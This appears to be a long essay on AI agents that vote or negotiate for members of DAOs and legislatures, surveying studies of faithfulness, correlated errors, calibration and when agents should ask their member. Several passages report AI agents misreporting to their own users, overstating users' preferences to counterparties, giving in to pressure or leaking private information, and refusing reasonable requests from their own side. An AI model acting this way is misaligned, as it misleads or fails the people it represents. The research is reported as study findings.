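Unlike a planted text, another agent can respond to a refusal and keep asking. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 language models that each represented one person in a conversation with someone else. In one example, an agent is selling a car for an owner who won't accept less than $12,000. The buyer offers $11,500 and threatens to leave, and the agent accepts. Li and Shi call this capitulation. They also checked whether agents gave away private information or refused reasonable requests from the people they represented.

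Nine models did harm in fewer than 20% of trials. Three did so in more than half, mainly by refusing to help their own side. These rates combine several kinds of failure, so they don't show how often an agent gave in to pressure. Li and Shi tried to improve the agents with a list of rules and with further training, but agents that leaked less also refused more. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate for customers.) An agent that rejects every approach from other agents would be hard to talk out of its member's position, but useless to a member who wants it to look for a compromise.

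Whether an agent holds to its member's view may depend more on the agent itself than on how persuasive the other agents are. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports 1,049 games in which one agent held money it was told to keep and another asked for it. Which agent held the money explained about half of the variation in the amount given, and which agent asked explained about 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Rewriting the appeal made no real difference, and the agents that kept their money were those that refused at the start. But the agents asking for money were not allowed to deceive, so the games did not test false claims like the ones Hall added.

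### The Stanford legislature

In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Fleming and Mayhew put the Stanford students' agents into a simulated legislature a week after the students had trained them. The agents voted on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could make public statements, pay other agents to change their votes, or sell its own vote. On every turn it saw the history, the running tally and any offers it had received. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced the promised vote whatever the agent said later. Students could watch their agents' reasoning on a screen but couldn't change or veto anything.

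One student's agent voted against her on all three proposals. It made no deals and gave no clear reason. The agent may have given in to pressure, but ordinary inaccuracy could also explain its votes. The agents had matched 62% of their students' votes the week before, and an agent with that accuracy would get all three votes wrong about 5% of the time. Among 30 such agents, one or two should get all three wrong even if they never met another agent. Accuracy was probably lower on such divisive proposals, which would make this result more common.

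Another student's agent changed sides on the proposal she cared about most, again without a clear justification. She wondered whether she had given it too little personality to defend her position against the others. To check this, testers would need to know how the agent would have voted alone. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, from Hall's research group, describes a prototype in which three forecasting agents must commit to their predictions before they see each other's. If agents in a legislature also had to commit to a vote before the session, testers could compare it with the final vote and get a flip rate for persuasion and bargaining together. They could then separate the votes an agent sold from those it changed for other reasons.

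A third student's agent sold its vote on the proposal he cared about least. It spent the tokens on the other two proposals, which mattered more to him, and he finished top of the class's token leaderboard. He said the sale was the part of the session that best matched his preferences. Nobody had told the agent to trade votes, and Hall and his colleagues say it may have been a fluke. The tokens were worthless outside the game, so the sale helped him only if the agent used them to buy useful votes. The published account doesn't say whether those votes affected a result.

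### When a contrary vote is faithful

Members of real legislatures often trade votes, and a member who cares much more about one proposal than another may want her agent to do the same. An agreement rate would count the traded vote as a mistake, just like an unexplained vote against her view.

Let s be how much she cares about the result of a proposal, and q the chance that changing one vote would change that result. If her agent gives up her vote on proposal A in return for another agent's vote on proposal B, the trade helps her when

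q(B) × s(B) > q(A) × s(A)

Suppose a member gives a security audit an importance of 9 and a new logo, which she dislikes, an importance of 2. Her agent can vote for the logo in return for another vote for the audit. If one vote has a 10% chance of deciding either proposal, the agent gives up 0.2 and gains 0.9, so it should make the trade. But if the logo vote is nearly tied and the audit is almost certain to pass, one vote might have a 50% chance of deciding the logo and only a 2% chance of deciding the audit. The agent would then give up 1.0 to gain 0.18, so the trade would be a bad one.

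Many of the Stanford agents ignored this second part and paid agents that were already voting their way. Such a payment usually gains them nothing, although a binding deal could stop a rival from buying the vote later.

Her yes-or-no votes show which side she takes on the audit and the logo, but not that the audit matters to her more than four times as much. The Stanford survey recorded only the side each student took, and Hall and his colleagues concluded that almost none of the agents could identify what their students would fight for or give up. A builder could ask the member to divide 100 points among several proposals, or offer her specific trades and see which she accepts. The formula also leaves out any principles she has about trading votes. Some members wouldn't sell a vote on certain subjects at any price, and others would consider all vote-selling corrupt.

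An agent that knows how strongly its member feels may still misstate the strength of that preference. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 bargaining games with eight language models. When agents had only written instructions, they presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 2.92% of games. When they could consult a user, played by another language model, this rose to 17.35%. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Such claims had little connection with better results. In a legislature, they could also make a member miss trades she would have welcomed.

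Agents gave their own users false or incomplete reports in 13% of the games with a user. The rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model the Stanford agents used, and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A member who wants to know why her agent voted against her should therefore check the record of its deals rather than rely on the agent's own account.

The member's approval of a trade is weak evidence too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, without asking them to approve any deal. The agents made 186 deals, and people were mostly satisfied. In parallel versions of the market, some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness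 of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

The Stanford student could easily have been in the same position. He knew his agent had sold a vote he didn't much need, but perhaps not whether it could have got twice as much. Testers would learn more by asking each member, before the session, which votes she would never sell and the lowest price she would accept for each of the others. They could keep some of these answers from the agent, as they do with held-out votes, and count how many of its deals fit her answers.

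## Does the group still reach the same decision when agents vote for its members?

Suppose 55% of a group's members favour a proposal, and every agent has a 75% chance of voting as its member would. The agents cast three quarters of the supporters' votes correctly and turn a quarter of the opponents' votes into yes votes by mistake, so expected support is

0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5%

The result stands, although one member in four got a vote she didn't want.

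Now suppose the agents are better with opponents and match 90% of them. The average agreement rate rises to about 82%, but expected support falls to

0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 45.75%

and the proposal fails. The agents became more accurate and reversed the decision, because too few mistaken yes votes were left to make up for the yes votes that supporters lost.

If s is the true support, a the agents' accuracy for supporters and b their accuracy for opponents, then

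agents' support = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

When a and b are equal and above 50%, the expected lead shrinks but stays on the same side. Random errors are more likely to erase or reverse a smaller lead. With 100 members and 75% accuracy, a proposal that 55 members favour would tie or fail about a third of the time. With 1,000 members and the same share in favour, it would do so about 4% of the time.

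### Errors that lean one way

Far more accurate agents can also reverse the result if all their errors favor the same side. If 55% of members support a proposal, and the agents vote correctly for every opponent but wrongly for one supporter in ten, they agree with 94.5% of members, but support falls to 49.5%.

A 55% majority is certain to hold only if fewer than 5% of the votes are wrong, since every error could favor the losing side. When 99% of members agree, nearly half of the votes could be wrong without changing the result. Many of the DAO votes in the dataset that Capponi and colleagues used were about that lopsided, so even poor agents would rarely have changed the results. But DAOs usually count tokens rather than members, so one mistake by the agent of a member with 6% of the voting power could reverse a 55% result.

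Real agents are unlikely to be equally accurate for both sides, since language models lean towards their own default opinions and, in the Brazilian study, predicted some groups less accurately than others. Qi and colleagues warn that group-level errors that don't cancel out can change the winner of a close election.

Adding more artificial voters doesn't correct a bias they share toward one candidate. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated the 2024 US presidential election with about 330,000 artificial voters. The simulation got four states wrong, all of which Trump won and the model gave to Harris. When the artificial voters had only demographic information, the states it got wrong again all went to Harris, even though each had thousands of voters. Liberal Republicans switched to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats switched to Trump.

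The lean can also favour the right. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) found a conservative bias of 3 to 5 percentage points in simulated South Korean elections. For the 2024 general election, its model picked the correct winner in 165 of 244 districts, or 67.6%. Neither study gave real people their own agents, but both suggest that a DAO should measure which way its agents' errors lean before relying on the agents.

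A DAO that has measured a and b on held-out votes can also work backwards from the agents' result:

estimated true support = (agents' support − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the example where the proposal failed, this gives (0.4575 − 0.10) / 0.65, which is the original 55%. Few members would accept a formula overturning a vote, and a and b may differ between subjects. But if the estimate and the count fall on opposite sides of 50%, the DAO has a good reason to ask members to vote themselves.

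### When agents make the same mistakes

The calculations for 100 and 1,000 members assume that each agent makes its mistakes independently. If all the agents run on one model, they may all misread the same sentence in a proposal. In the extreme case, all the agents vote correctly on three proposals out of four and against their members on the fourth.

If the agents all make their errors on the same proposals, each agent is still right 75% of the time, and support still averages 52.5%. But support on any one proposal is either 55% or 45%, so the group makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time, however many members it has. If the errors were independent, a group of 10,000 would almost never make the wrong decision.

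Agents can also share some of their errors without sharing all of them. A common way to express this is the number of independent agents that would be equally useful:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same model and answered forecasting questions. At that correlation, ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a million would be worth about 1.5. A market of ten agents got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone.

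Using models from several companies may help less than one would hope. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

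The correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* probably exaggerate the problem. Each error is the difference between a model's stated probability and what happened, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

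Forecasting agents also all try to answer the same question correctly, whereas voting agents serve members with different views. Different instructions ought to make voting agents' mistakes less alike, but *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that personal agents lose some of these differences.

Habermolt is a public website where people's agents hold the kind of discussion that the Cooperative AI Foundation proposed. An agent joins a discussion on its own when it judges that its notes on its user are sufficient. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, and it then interviews her on the topic first. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more similar, averaging 0.745, than those based on a topic interview, which averaged 0.649. In one discussion,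 36 of 54 agents began their opinions with the words "Technical safety governance is".

Agents that users ran outside the website, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, at 0.747. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive either. The evidence is thin, since only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an extra interview may be unusual. Users may also have actually agreed with one another. Still, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a version of the study by Peng and colleagues, reports the same tendency in digital twins, whose answers varied less than people's. If agents fill gaps in their notes with the model's usual opinion, they will make the same mistake for every member who hasn't mentioned the subject.

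### 180 students and 180 agents

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compares a group's decision with that of its AI counterparts. In an online experiment, 180 university students had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs in Zurich. They chose among 24 nature, culture and transport projects across four districts. Each project cost 5,000 or 10,000 francs. Yang and colleagues then had 180 agents vote on the same list.

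The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo or LLaMA-2, both long outdated. Some were told only that they were students in Zurich. Others had a persona built from one student's survey answers, which covered her district, her interest in each type of project and how much she cared about cost.

Yang and colleagues compared individual ballots with the Jaccard similarity:

J = projects that both chose / projects that at least one chose

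If a student and her agent each pick five projects and have two in common, they have picked eight different projects between them, so J is 2/8, or 0.25. Random picks would average about 0.13. To compare results for the whole group, the researchers ranked all 24 projects by the students' votes and again by the agents' votes, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau.

| Agents | Individual ballots (J) | Group ranking (tau) |
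|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 with personas | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Even the best agents shared only about two of their five choices with their students, yet their group ranking put roughly 77% of the pairs of projects in the students' order. Some of the individual errors evidently cancelled out. The remaining difference was still large compared with the effect of changing the ballot. When the students themselves used four kinds of ballot, the resulting rankings agreed on about 90% of pairs on average (a tau of 0.81).

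Other errors didn't cancel out. Without personas, GPT-4 agents strongly favoured transport, especially cycling projects, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the model was stereotyping students. Personas reduced this bias but made the agents vote too often for their own district and favourite type of project. The students gave only about half of their votes to these.

The order of the list also affected the result. When Yang and colleagues reversed it, LLaMA-2's group ranking changed enough that tau fell to −0.2. Each agent still explained its choices convincingly, so a student who read her own agent's explanation would have noticed nothing wrong. Because every agent saw the same list, its order could bias them all in the same direction. A DAO could avoid this by randomizing the order of the options separately for each agent.

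The agents' ballots were also more alike than people's. When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, students approved anywhere from 2 to 24, while half of the GPT-4 agents approved five or fewer. Yang and colleagues then raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, from 1 to 1.5. The average difference between GPT-4's ballots rose from 0.44 to 0.67, but the group ranking's tau barely changed, going from 0.39 to 0.37. Random variation makes the agents look more like a human group, but it doesn't bring any agent's votes closer to its own member's.

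### Three standards for a representative

If the group's decision is what matters, a good representative could be defined as one that doesn't change that decision. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, a Google DeepMind study by Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), proposes a definition of this kind, which also covers discussions where people can respond to each other's ideas over several rounds.

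In this notation, x is the situation so far and u is what the participants say or do next. People's behaviour is π*, so π*(u | x) is the probability that they do u in situation x. When agents replace some or all of the people, the behaviour becomes π̃. A mechanism τ, such as a voting rule or a mediator, determines the next situation from the current one and the participants' actions. The last situation is the outcome, ω.

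The strictest standard is the same behaviour in every situation:

π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x) for every x and u

An agent that meets this standard is a clone of its member, down to her spelling mistakes.

A looser standard requires the same effect at each step. Choose any way of scoring a situation together with what people do in it, and call the score Q. Let B(π, τ)Q be the score one should expect one step later, when participants behave according to π under mechanism τ. The agents meet the standard if

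B(π̃, τ)Q = B(π*, τ)Q for every τ and Q being considered

The loosest standard requires only the same expected payoffs at the end. Q now scores the final outcome, for example by how much each participant likes it, and the calculation runs through all T steps:

B₁(π̃, τ) … B_T(π̃, τ)Q = B₁(π*, τ) … B_T(π*, τ)Q

The expected value of Q(ω) has to be the same when agents vote as when people vote, for every τ and Q considered.

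Anything that meets a stricter standard also meets the looser ones:

same behaviour ⊆ same effect at each step ⊆ same expected payoffs

Agents that behave exactly like people will have the same effect on whatever comes next. And if every single step has the same effect on every score, a chain of such steps must end with the same expected payoffs. (The proof requires that the expected score after a step is itself one of the scores being considered.)

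The reverse isn't true. Suppose a member is often rude, and her agent makes exactly her arguments but always politely. The agent isn't a clone, and it fails the step-by-step standard because one possible Q is a score for politeness. But if the mediator ignores tone and nobody's payoff depends on it, the agent leads to the same expected payoffs.

This is the main reason Jarrett and colleagues prefer the payoff standard. Cloning requires an agent to copy details that don't affect the outcome. Comparing replies one at a time can also miss problems, because small differences may grow as the mediator and participants react to them over several rounds.

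They measure how far a set of agents falls short with a score they call representativity:

representativity = max over τ and Q of L(expected Q(ω) with people, expected Q(ω) with agents)

L measures the gap between the two payoffs, so despite the name, a lower score is better and 0 is perfect. Taking the maximum means the agents have to do well even under the mechanism and payoffs that suit them least.

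### Replacing people in 1,662 discussions

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. In each, three to five participants wrote opinions on a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. A language model drafted a statement the group might agree on, each participant critiqued it, and the model revised it.

The agents wrote only the critiques. They ran on versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, both small by current standards. The researchers fine-tuned them on 1,332 of the discussions and tested them on the other 330, with no person or question appearing in both sets. Each agent read the draft, the participant's opinion on the question, and her opinions and critiques on other questions. Agents that had only demographics as additional information predicted people's critiques much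 less well.

In the wealth-tax discussion, one participant agreed with the draft but worried that a tax that was too severe would drive rich people away. The small fine-tuned model wrote that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances. The large fine-tuned model also wrote that it agreed, but added that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people leave. Without fine-tuning, both models wrote responses questioning whether the tax made sense.

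When agents without fine-tuning replaced one participant or the whole group, the people replaced got clearly lower payoffs from the revised statements. With fine-tuned agents, the payoffs fell little or not at all in either case. A second language model compared the revised statements with those based on people's real critiques. When only one critique changed, the agents differed little, and even the worst was only 13% below the maximum. When all the critiques changed, the worst was 30% below, and the large fine-tuned model did noticeably better than the others.

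Another language model, trained on data from the earlier experiments, predicted how much each participant would agree with these statements, which the participants never judged themselves. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be much firmer evidence. They also say the agents are for simulating discussions, and they don't propose replacing people with agents in real decisions.

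The task was also easier than voting, because each agent had the participant's opinion on the question under discussion. The researchers noticed that the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques, so replacing one person may have done little harm partly because one person's critique has little influence. Testers could check this by deleting the critique. If the payoff hardly changed, an agent's good score would be weak evidence that it represented the participant well.

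### Is a harmless mistake faithful?

Suppose 70 of 100 members support a proposal, and one supporter's agent votes Against by mistake. The proposal still passes, 69 to 31. If the test checks only whether this proposal passes by majority vote, the agent gets a perfect representativity score of 0. Had the members been split 51 to 49, the same mistake would have produced a tie, and the agent would have failed the test. The agent's score therefore depends on how other people vote, even when its member's view and its own vote stay the same.

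Two mistakes can also cancel out. If one supporter's agent votes Against and one opponent's agent votes For, the group's decision and even its vote count stay the same, although both agents misrepresented their members.

Jarrett and colleagues have a partial answer, because their definition takes the worst case over a range of mechanisms. If the range includes a rule under which this member's vote alone decides, the mistake changes the outcome. The outcome can also include the published record of votes. Shareholders sometimes vote against a pay package that is sure to pass because they want the board to see how many object, so a wrong vote changes something they care about. But with these additions, the payoff standard for a simple vote requires almost the same thing as matching the member's vote. The experiment tested a much weaker version of the standard, with one mediator and one payoff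 model.

The equal-payoffs standard has the opposite problem when an agent does better than its member, because it counts the better result as a failure. For example, an agent might trade a vote on a logo for a vote on a security audit and win its member an outcome she would not have secured herself.

A member may even want her agent to misstate her view. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to study what people would strategically reveal to an AI that represents them. If a DAO sets a budget by averaging everyone's requests, a member who wants $200,000 and expects the others to ask for less may tell her agent to request $500,000 to bring the average closer to $200,000.

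Checking whether the group reaches the same decision is therefore a good way to test how a system of agents affects the group, but it doesn't reliably show whether an individual agent represents its member faithfully, so a DAO would need to test both.

### Voting for people who stay away

So far, "the same decision" has meant the decision the members would have made if they had all voted themselves. In most DAOs and shareholder meetings, many members don't vote, so agents would often vote alongside people.

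Even errors that favour neither side can reverse a group's decision when the members who vote and those who stay away lean in opposite directions. Suppose 40 of 100 members vote, and 24 of them support a proposal. Of the 60 who stay away, 25 support it and 35 oppose it. With full turnout, the proposal would fail with 49 yes votes. If agents vote for the absent members and are right 75% of the time for both supporters and opponents, they cast 27.5 yes votes on average. That raises the average total to 51.5, enough to pass. The errors shrink the absent members' majority against the proposal but don't affect the voters' majority for it.

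*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) studied absent voters using data from Aarau, a Swiss town whose residents voted in 2023 on which local projects to fund. The study gave language models the survey answers of people who had voted, including their politics and the types of project they liked. The models' individual choices matched the real ballots by only 5.7% on average, but the winning projects matched by 69.9% on average under two proportional ways of counting.

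One proportional method, called equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it out of their parts. The usual method funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. The match between the group's decisions with and without agents voting was 31.6% higher under the proportional methods than under the usual method, or 22.8% higher when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winning projects.

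When Majumdar and colleagues removed 80% of the voters under equal shares and didn't replace them, 84% of the winners stayed the same. Cheap projects need few supporters under this method, so they tend to win whoever votes. The researchers conclude that fair counting protects a group from AI errors, but since the result changes little even without most of the votes, preserving it is little evidence that agents represent members well. A test should also show how random ballots would have scored.

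The researchers then removed people whose survey answers suggested that they were likely to abstain, and let AI vote for them. Of 252 voters, 126 had low engagement. Agents voting for 94 of these recovered up to 50% more of the lost result than agents voting for randomly chosen people. However, the researchers knew the right answer only because everyone in the data had voted, and real abstainers may be harder to predict. Some people also abstain on purpose, and an agent that voted for them would erase the message this sends. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), which summarises the same research, notes that this message can be powerful.

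Agents may be more useful when a group votes repeatedly and tries to give everyone a turn at winning. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 voters, split into a majority of 14 and a minority of 6, who chose among five options 50 times. Under one rule they tested, a voter's weight grows every round and drops when an option she approved wins. If she is absent, her weight keeps growing even when she would have approved the winner, so she returns with far too much influence.

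Shah and colleagues gave absent voters agents that learned from their earlier votes. The agents were simple statistical models, not language models, and estimated how much a voter cares about features such as cost. With the agents, voters went fewer rounds in a row without a winner they approved of, and influence was generally more equal than when absent voters weren't counted. This held until people missed more than about half of the votes, after which fairness declined.

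The simulated voters followed almost the same formula that the agents were trying to learn, a big advantage that agents for real people won't have. Shah and colleagues also count an agent-assisted decision as preserved if it matches either the result with full turnout or the result without the absent voters. Suppose a vote with full turnout would choose a park, but the members present would choose a car park. If the group still chooses the car park when agents vote for the absent members, the decision counts as preserved, even though the agents didn't change the result.

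## How faithful must an agent be before it votes without asking?

No agent always votes as its member would, but people who decide for others don't always choose as those others would either. Legislators vote for their constituents, relatives choose treatment for unconscious patients, and human delegates vote with other people's tokens. How often their choices differ from those of the people they represent shows roughly how much unfaithfulness people tolerate.

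### How well people represent each other

Members of the US House of Representatives vote as their constituents would about 55% of the time. *Congressional Representation*, by Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, compared people's survey answers on whether they supported particular bills with how their own representatives voted, using surveys from 2006 to 2018 and 44 House votes. A coin toss would match 50% of constituents, and always siding with the district's majority would match only 60% on a typical issue, because a representative has one vote for the whole district and the typical split was 60–40.

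*When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compares legislators with the majority in their district instead. It uses 33 state laws that citizens challenged in a referendum, so voters and legislators voted on exactly the same laws. Of 4,192 votes by legislators, 66% matched the district's majority. Legislators probably do better on ordinary laws, which nobody challenges. But in a district split 60–40, a legislator who sides with the majority 66% of the time agrees on average with 0.66 × 60% + 0.34 × 40%, or about 53%, of individual constituents. The 66% and the 55% may therefore reflect a similar quality of representation.

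When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the district's wishes, the legislator voted with ideology 72% of the time. Matsusaka found no reliable sign that close elections or media attention made legislators more likely to follow their district. Voters seem to get better representation by choosing a legislator who already agrees with them than by threatening to replace one. This is a reason to test an agent before appointing it rather than count on correcting it later.

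Relatives are a closer comparison, because each speaks for one person. Most US states tell doctors to ask a relative what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by Shalowitz and colleagues, reviews 16 studies that tested how well people predict those choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their relatives or chosen representatives separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the guesses were right 68% of the time. According to a summary in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, accuracy was 79% for questions about the patient's current health but only 58% for questions about dementia. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median accuracy of 71% and a range from 33% to 100%.

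Most of this accuracy may not require knowing the patient. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried a simple rule based on what most Americans want. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the same set of cases, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives were right 78.4% of the time.

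*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* shows the same problem more starkly. Surrogates were 96% accurate in predicting whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so always answering yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18.

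The Stanford students' agents scored 62%, above the House and below the relatives, but the scores can't be used to rank their faithfulness because the tasks differed. A representative can't match all constituents when they disagree with one another, while a personal agent has only one member to match. The relatives mostly answered questions about life support, on which many people want the same thing, whereas the students voted on shareholder proposals. A DAO could compare an agent with a human delegate by having both predict the same member's votes, using votes that neither has seen.

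They should also use the same measure. Matsusaka's companion paper, *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, distinguishes matching constituents' opinion from varying with it. Legislators might be more likely to back a law the more their voters support it, yet still back it where only 45% do. Likewise, an agent can rank proposals much as its member would but still approve too many of them.

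People may also accept a less accurate representative because they care who decides. Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether it matters more which treatment a patient gets or who chooses it. A patient may want her daughter to decide even if a formula would predict her wishes more accurately. Few members will feel that way about software, so an agent probably needs a better record of accuracy than a trusted person does.

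### Do token holders reward good delegates?

The best evidence from a DAO comes from MakerDAO, which issues loans in its own dollar-linked currency. Holders of its MKR token can lend their votes to a human delegate and withdraw them at any time. Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, studied 280 yes-or-no proposals from October 2021 to October 2023 and found that holders delegated more tokens to delegates who voted "correctly". When a delegate's share of correct votes was one standard deviation higher, the tokens delegated to them grew by an extra 1.5 percentage points over the next 30 days, compared with average growth of about 2%.

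"Correct" here means good for the token's price. For each proposal, Fan and colleagues found the day when one side reached half of the expected votes and checked whether MKR then rose or fell relative to the cryptocurrency market. If MKR rose after Yes reached that point, a Yes vote was correct. Prices also move for other reasons, and the classification had only a 30% correlation with the mood of the forum discussion.

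By this standard, delegates were correct 44% of the time on average. They voted Yes 82% of the time, while the method classified only 127 of the 280 proposals as good for the price. The 44% doesn't measure how often delegates agreed with the holders they represented, because a holder might oppose a proposal that raises the price, and a delegate who voted No for her would count as wrong.

The study suggests that token holders notice something about how their delegates vote, although this is a correlation that may have other causes. Delegates who owned more MKR were correct more often, and those who owned tokens with competing interests were correct less often. An AI agent has no savings to protect, but the company that runs it might have a financial interest in how it votes.

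### When the agent should ask

Human records can't supply a pass mark, and a member doesn't need the same one for every vote anyway, because a mistake about a logo costs her less than a mistake about a security contract. Let p be the chance that the agent's choice is the one she would make, L the cost to her of a wrong vote, and c the cost of asking her. The agent should ask when

(1 − p)L > c

The left side is her expected loss if the agent votes without asking. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of being right and asking her counts as a loss of 1. If a wrong vote counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss from voting is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent should ask. If a wrong vote counts as a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.4, so the agent should vote.

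Rearranging the rule gives the accuracy an agent needs before it votes alone:

p ≥ 1 − c/L

With c = 1, the threshold is 80% when the loss from a wrong vote is 5, 90% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. When the loss is 2 or less, a yes-or-no question is never worth asking, because even a guess is right half the time.

The rule assumes that the member gives the answer she would give after reading the proposal. If she replies from her phone in ten seconds, she may not. Call the chance that her reply is right m. Asking is then worthwhile only when

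(m − p)L > c

Suppose an agent is 80% likely to be right about a vote with L = 10, and the member's quick replies are right 85% of the time (m = 0.85). Asking her gains her (0.85 − 0.80) × 10 = 0.5, but she loses 1 by being asked. The agent should either vote without asking or give her a summary good enough to raise m.

Asking also gets more expensive the more often the agent does it. Buterin, as quoted in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting*, says that people who have to make decisions every week take part eagerly for the first month and then lose interest, even in staying informed. An agent should therefore save its questions for the votes with the largest expected loss:

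| Proposal | p | L | (1 − p)L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security contract | 90% | 30 | 3.0 |
| Fee increase | 80% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Marketing grant | 55% | 4 | 1.8 |
| New logo | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Translated documentation | 95% | 2 | 0.1 |

At c = 1, the agent asks the member about the contract, the fee and the grant. It asks about the contract even though it can predict her view fairly confidently, and votes on the logo without asking even though its prediction there is only a guess. If she will answer only one question this month, the agent should ask about the contract.

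An agent that considers only its own member's losses may ask too rarely to protect the group. Suppose each of 10,000 members would lose $20 if a bad proposal passed, and one vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. A wrong vote costs each member about two cents on average, so no agent asks. If the agents all make the same mistake about the proposal, it passes and the members lose $200,000 in total. A DAO could prevent this by requiring agents to ask a random group of members about every large proposal, even when the individual rule would let them vote without asking.

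### When the agent misjudges its own accuracy

The agent can only estimate p, and the rule fails if that estimate is badly calibrated. Suppose the agent reports being 95% sure on a set of votes but is right on only 80% of them. With L = 10 and c = 1, it calculates an expected loss of 0.5 per vote and votes without asking. The real expected loss is 2, so it should have asked. An underconfident agent would bother its member about votes it could have cast correctly.

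An agent can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident on the votes that matter most to the member. Suppose it reports 90% confidence on each of 100 proposals and is right on 90, which is perfect calibration overall. It got 76 of the 80 small grants right, but only 14 of the 20 changes to the DAO's rules, or 70%. If a wrong vote on a rule change means a loss of 5, the agent calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and never asks, when the true figure is 1.5. Testers should check calibration separately on the votes that matter most, although these usually have the least data.

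The calibration results from Small and colleagues and from Park and colleagues are mildly encouraging about language models, but neither shows whether a personal agent would be overconfident about its member's most important votes.

Research on relatives gives a reason to check. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples that also summarises earlier work, reports that talking about a patient's wishes doesn't clearly make surrogates more accurate, but does make them less likely to say they don't know. However, a 1994 study listed in the dementia review linked earlier discussions to a 29% increase in accuracy. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites research on dialysis patients in which only 35% of surrogates agreed with the patient about the goals of care, and the surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they agreed.

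An interview might likewise give an agent more to say about its member without improving its votes. A tester can check by recording the agent's votes and confidence on the same proposals before and after the interview. If confidence rises from 70% to 90% but accuracy rises only from 70% to 75%, the builder should correct the confidence before using it in the rule. The simplest correction is to replace the agent's stated 90% with the 75% accuracy it achieved on held-out votes.

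### Buterin's proposal and the alternatives

In February 2026, Buterin proposed a personal agent that votes by itself but asks its member when it is unsure and the matter is important. This is close to the rule above, which multiplies uncertainty by importance.

A builder could make the mistake of testing confidence and the loss from a wrong vote separately. Suppose an agent asks only when it is less than 85% sure and the loss from a wrong vote is at least 10. It would ask only about the fee increase in the table. It would vote alone on the security contract, where the member has the most to lose, because its 90% confidence is above the cutoff.

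Someone also has to decide which proposals are important. If the language model decides, it may treat a contract without competing bids as routine even though its member has complained about such contracts for years. She could instead tell the agent in advance roughly how much a wrong vote on each type of proposal would matter to her. As a cruder safeguard, Kirill's agent votes only on small, simple matters.

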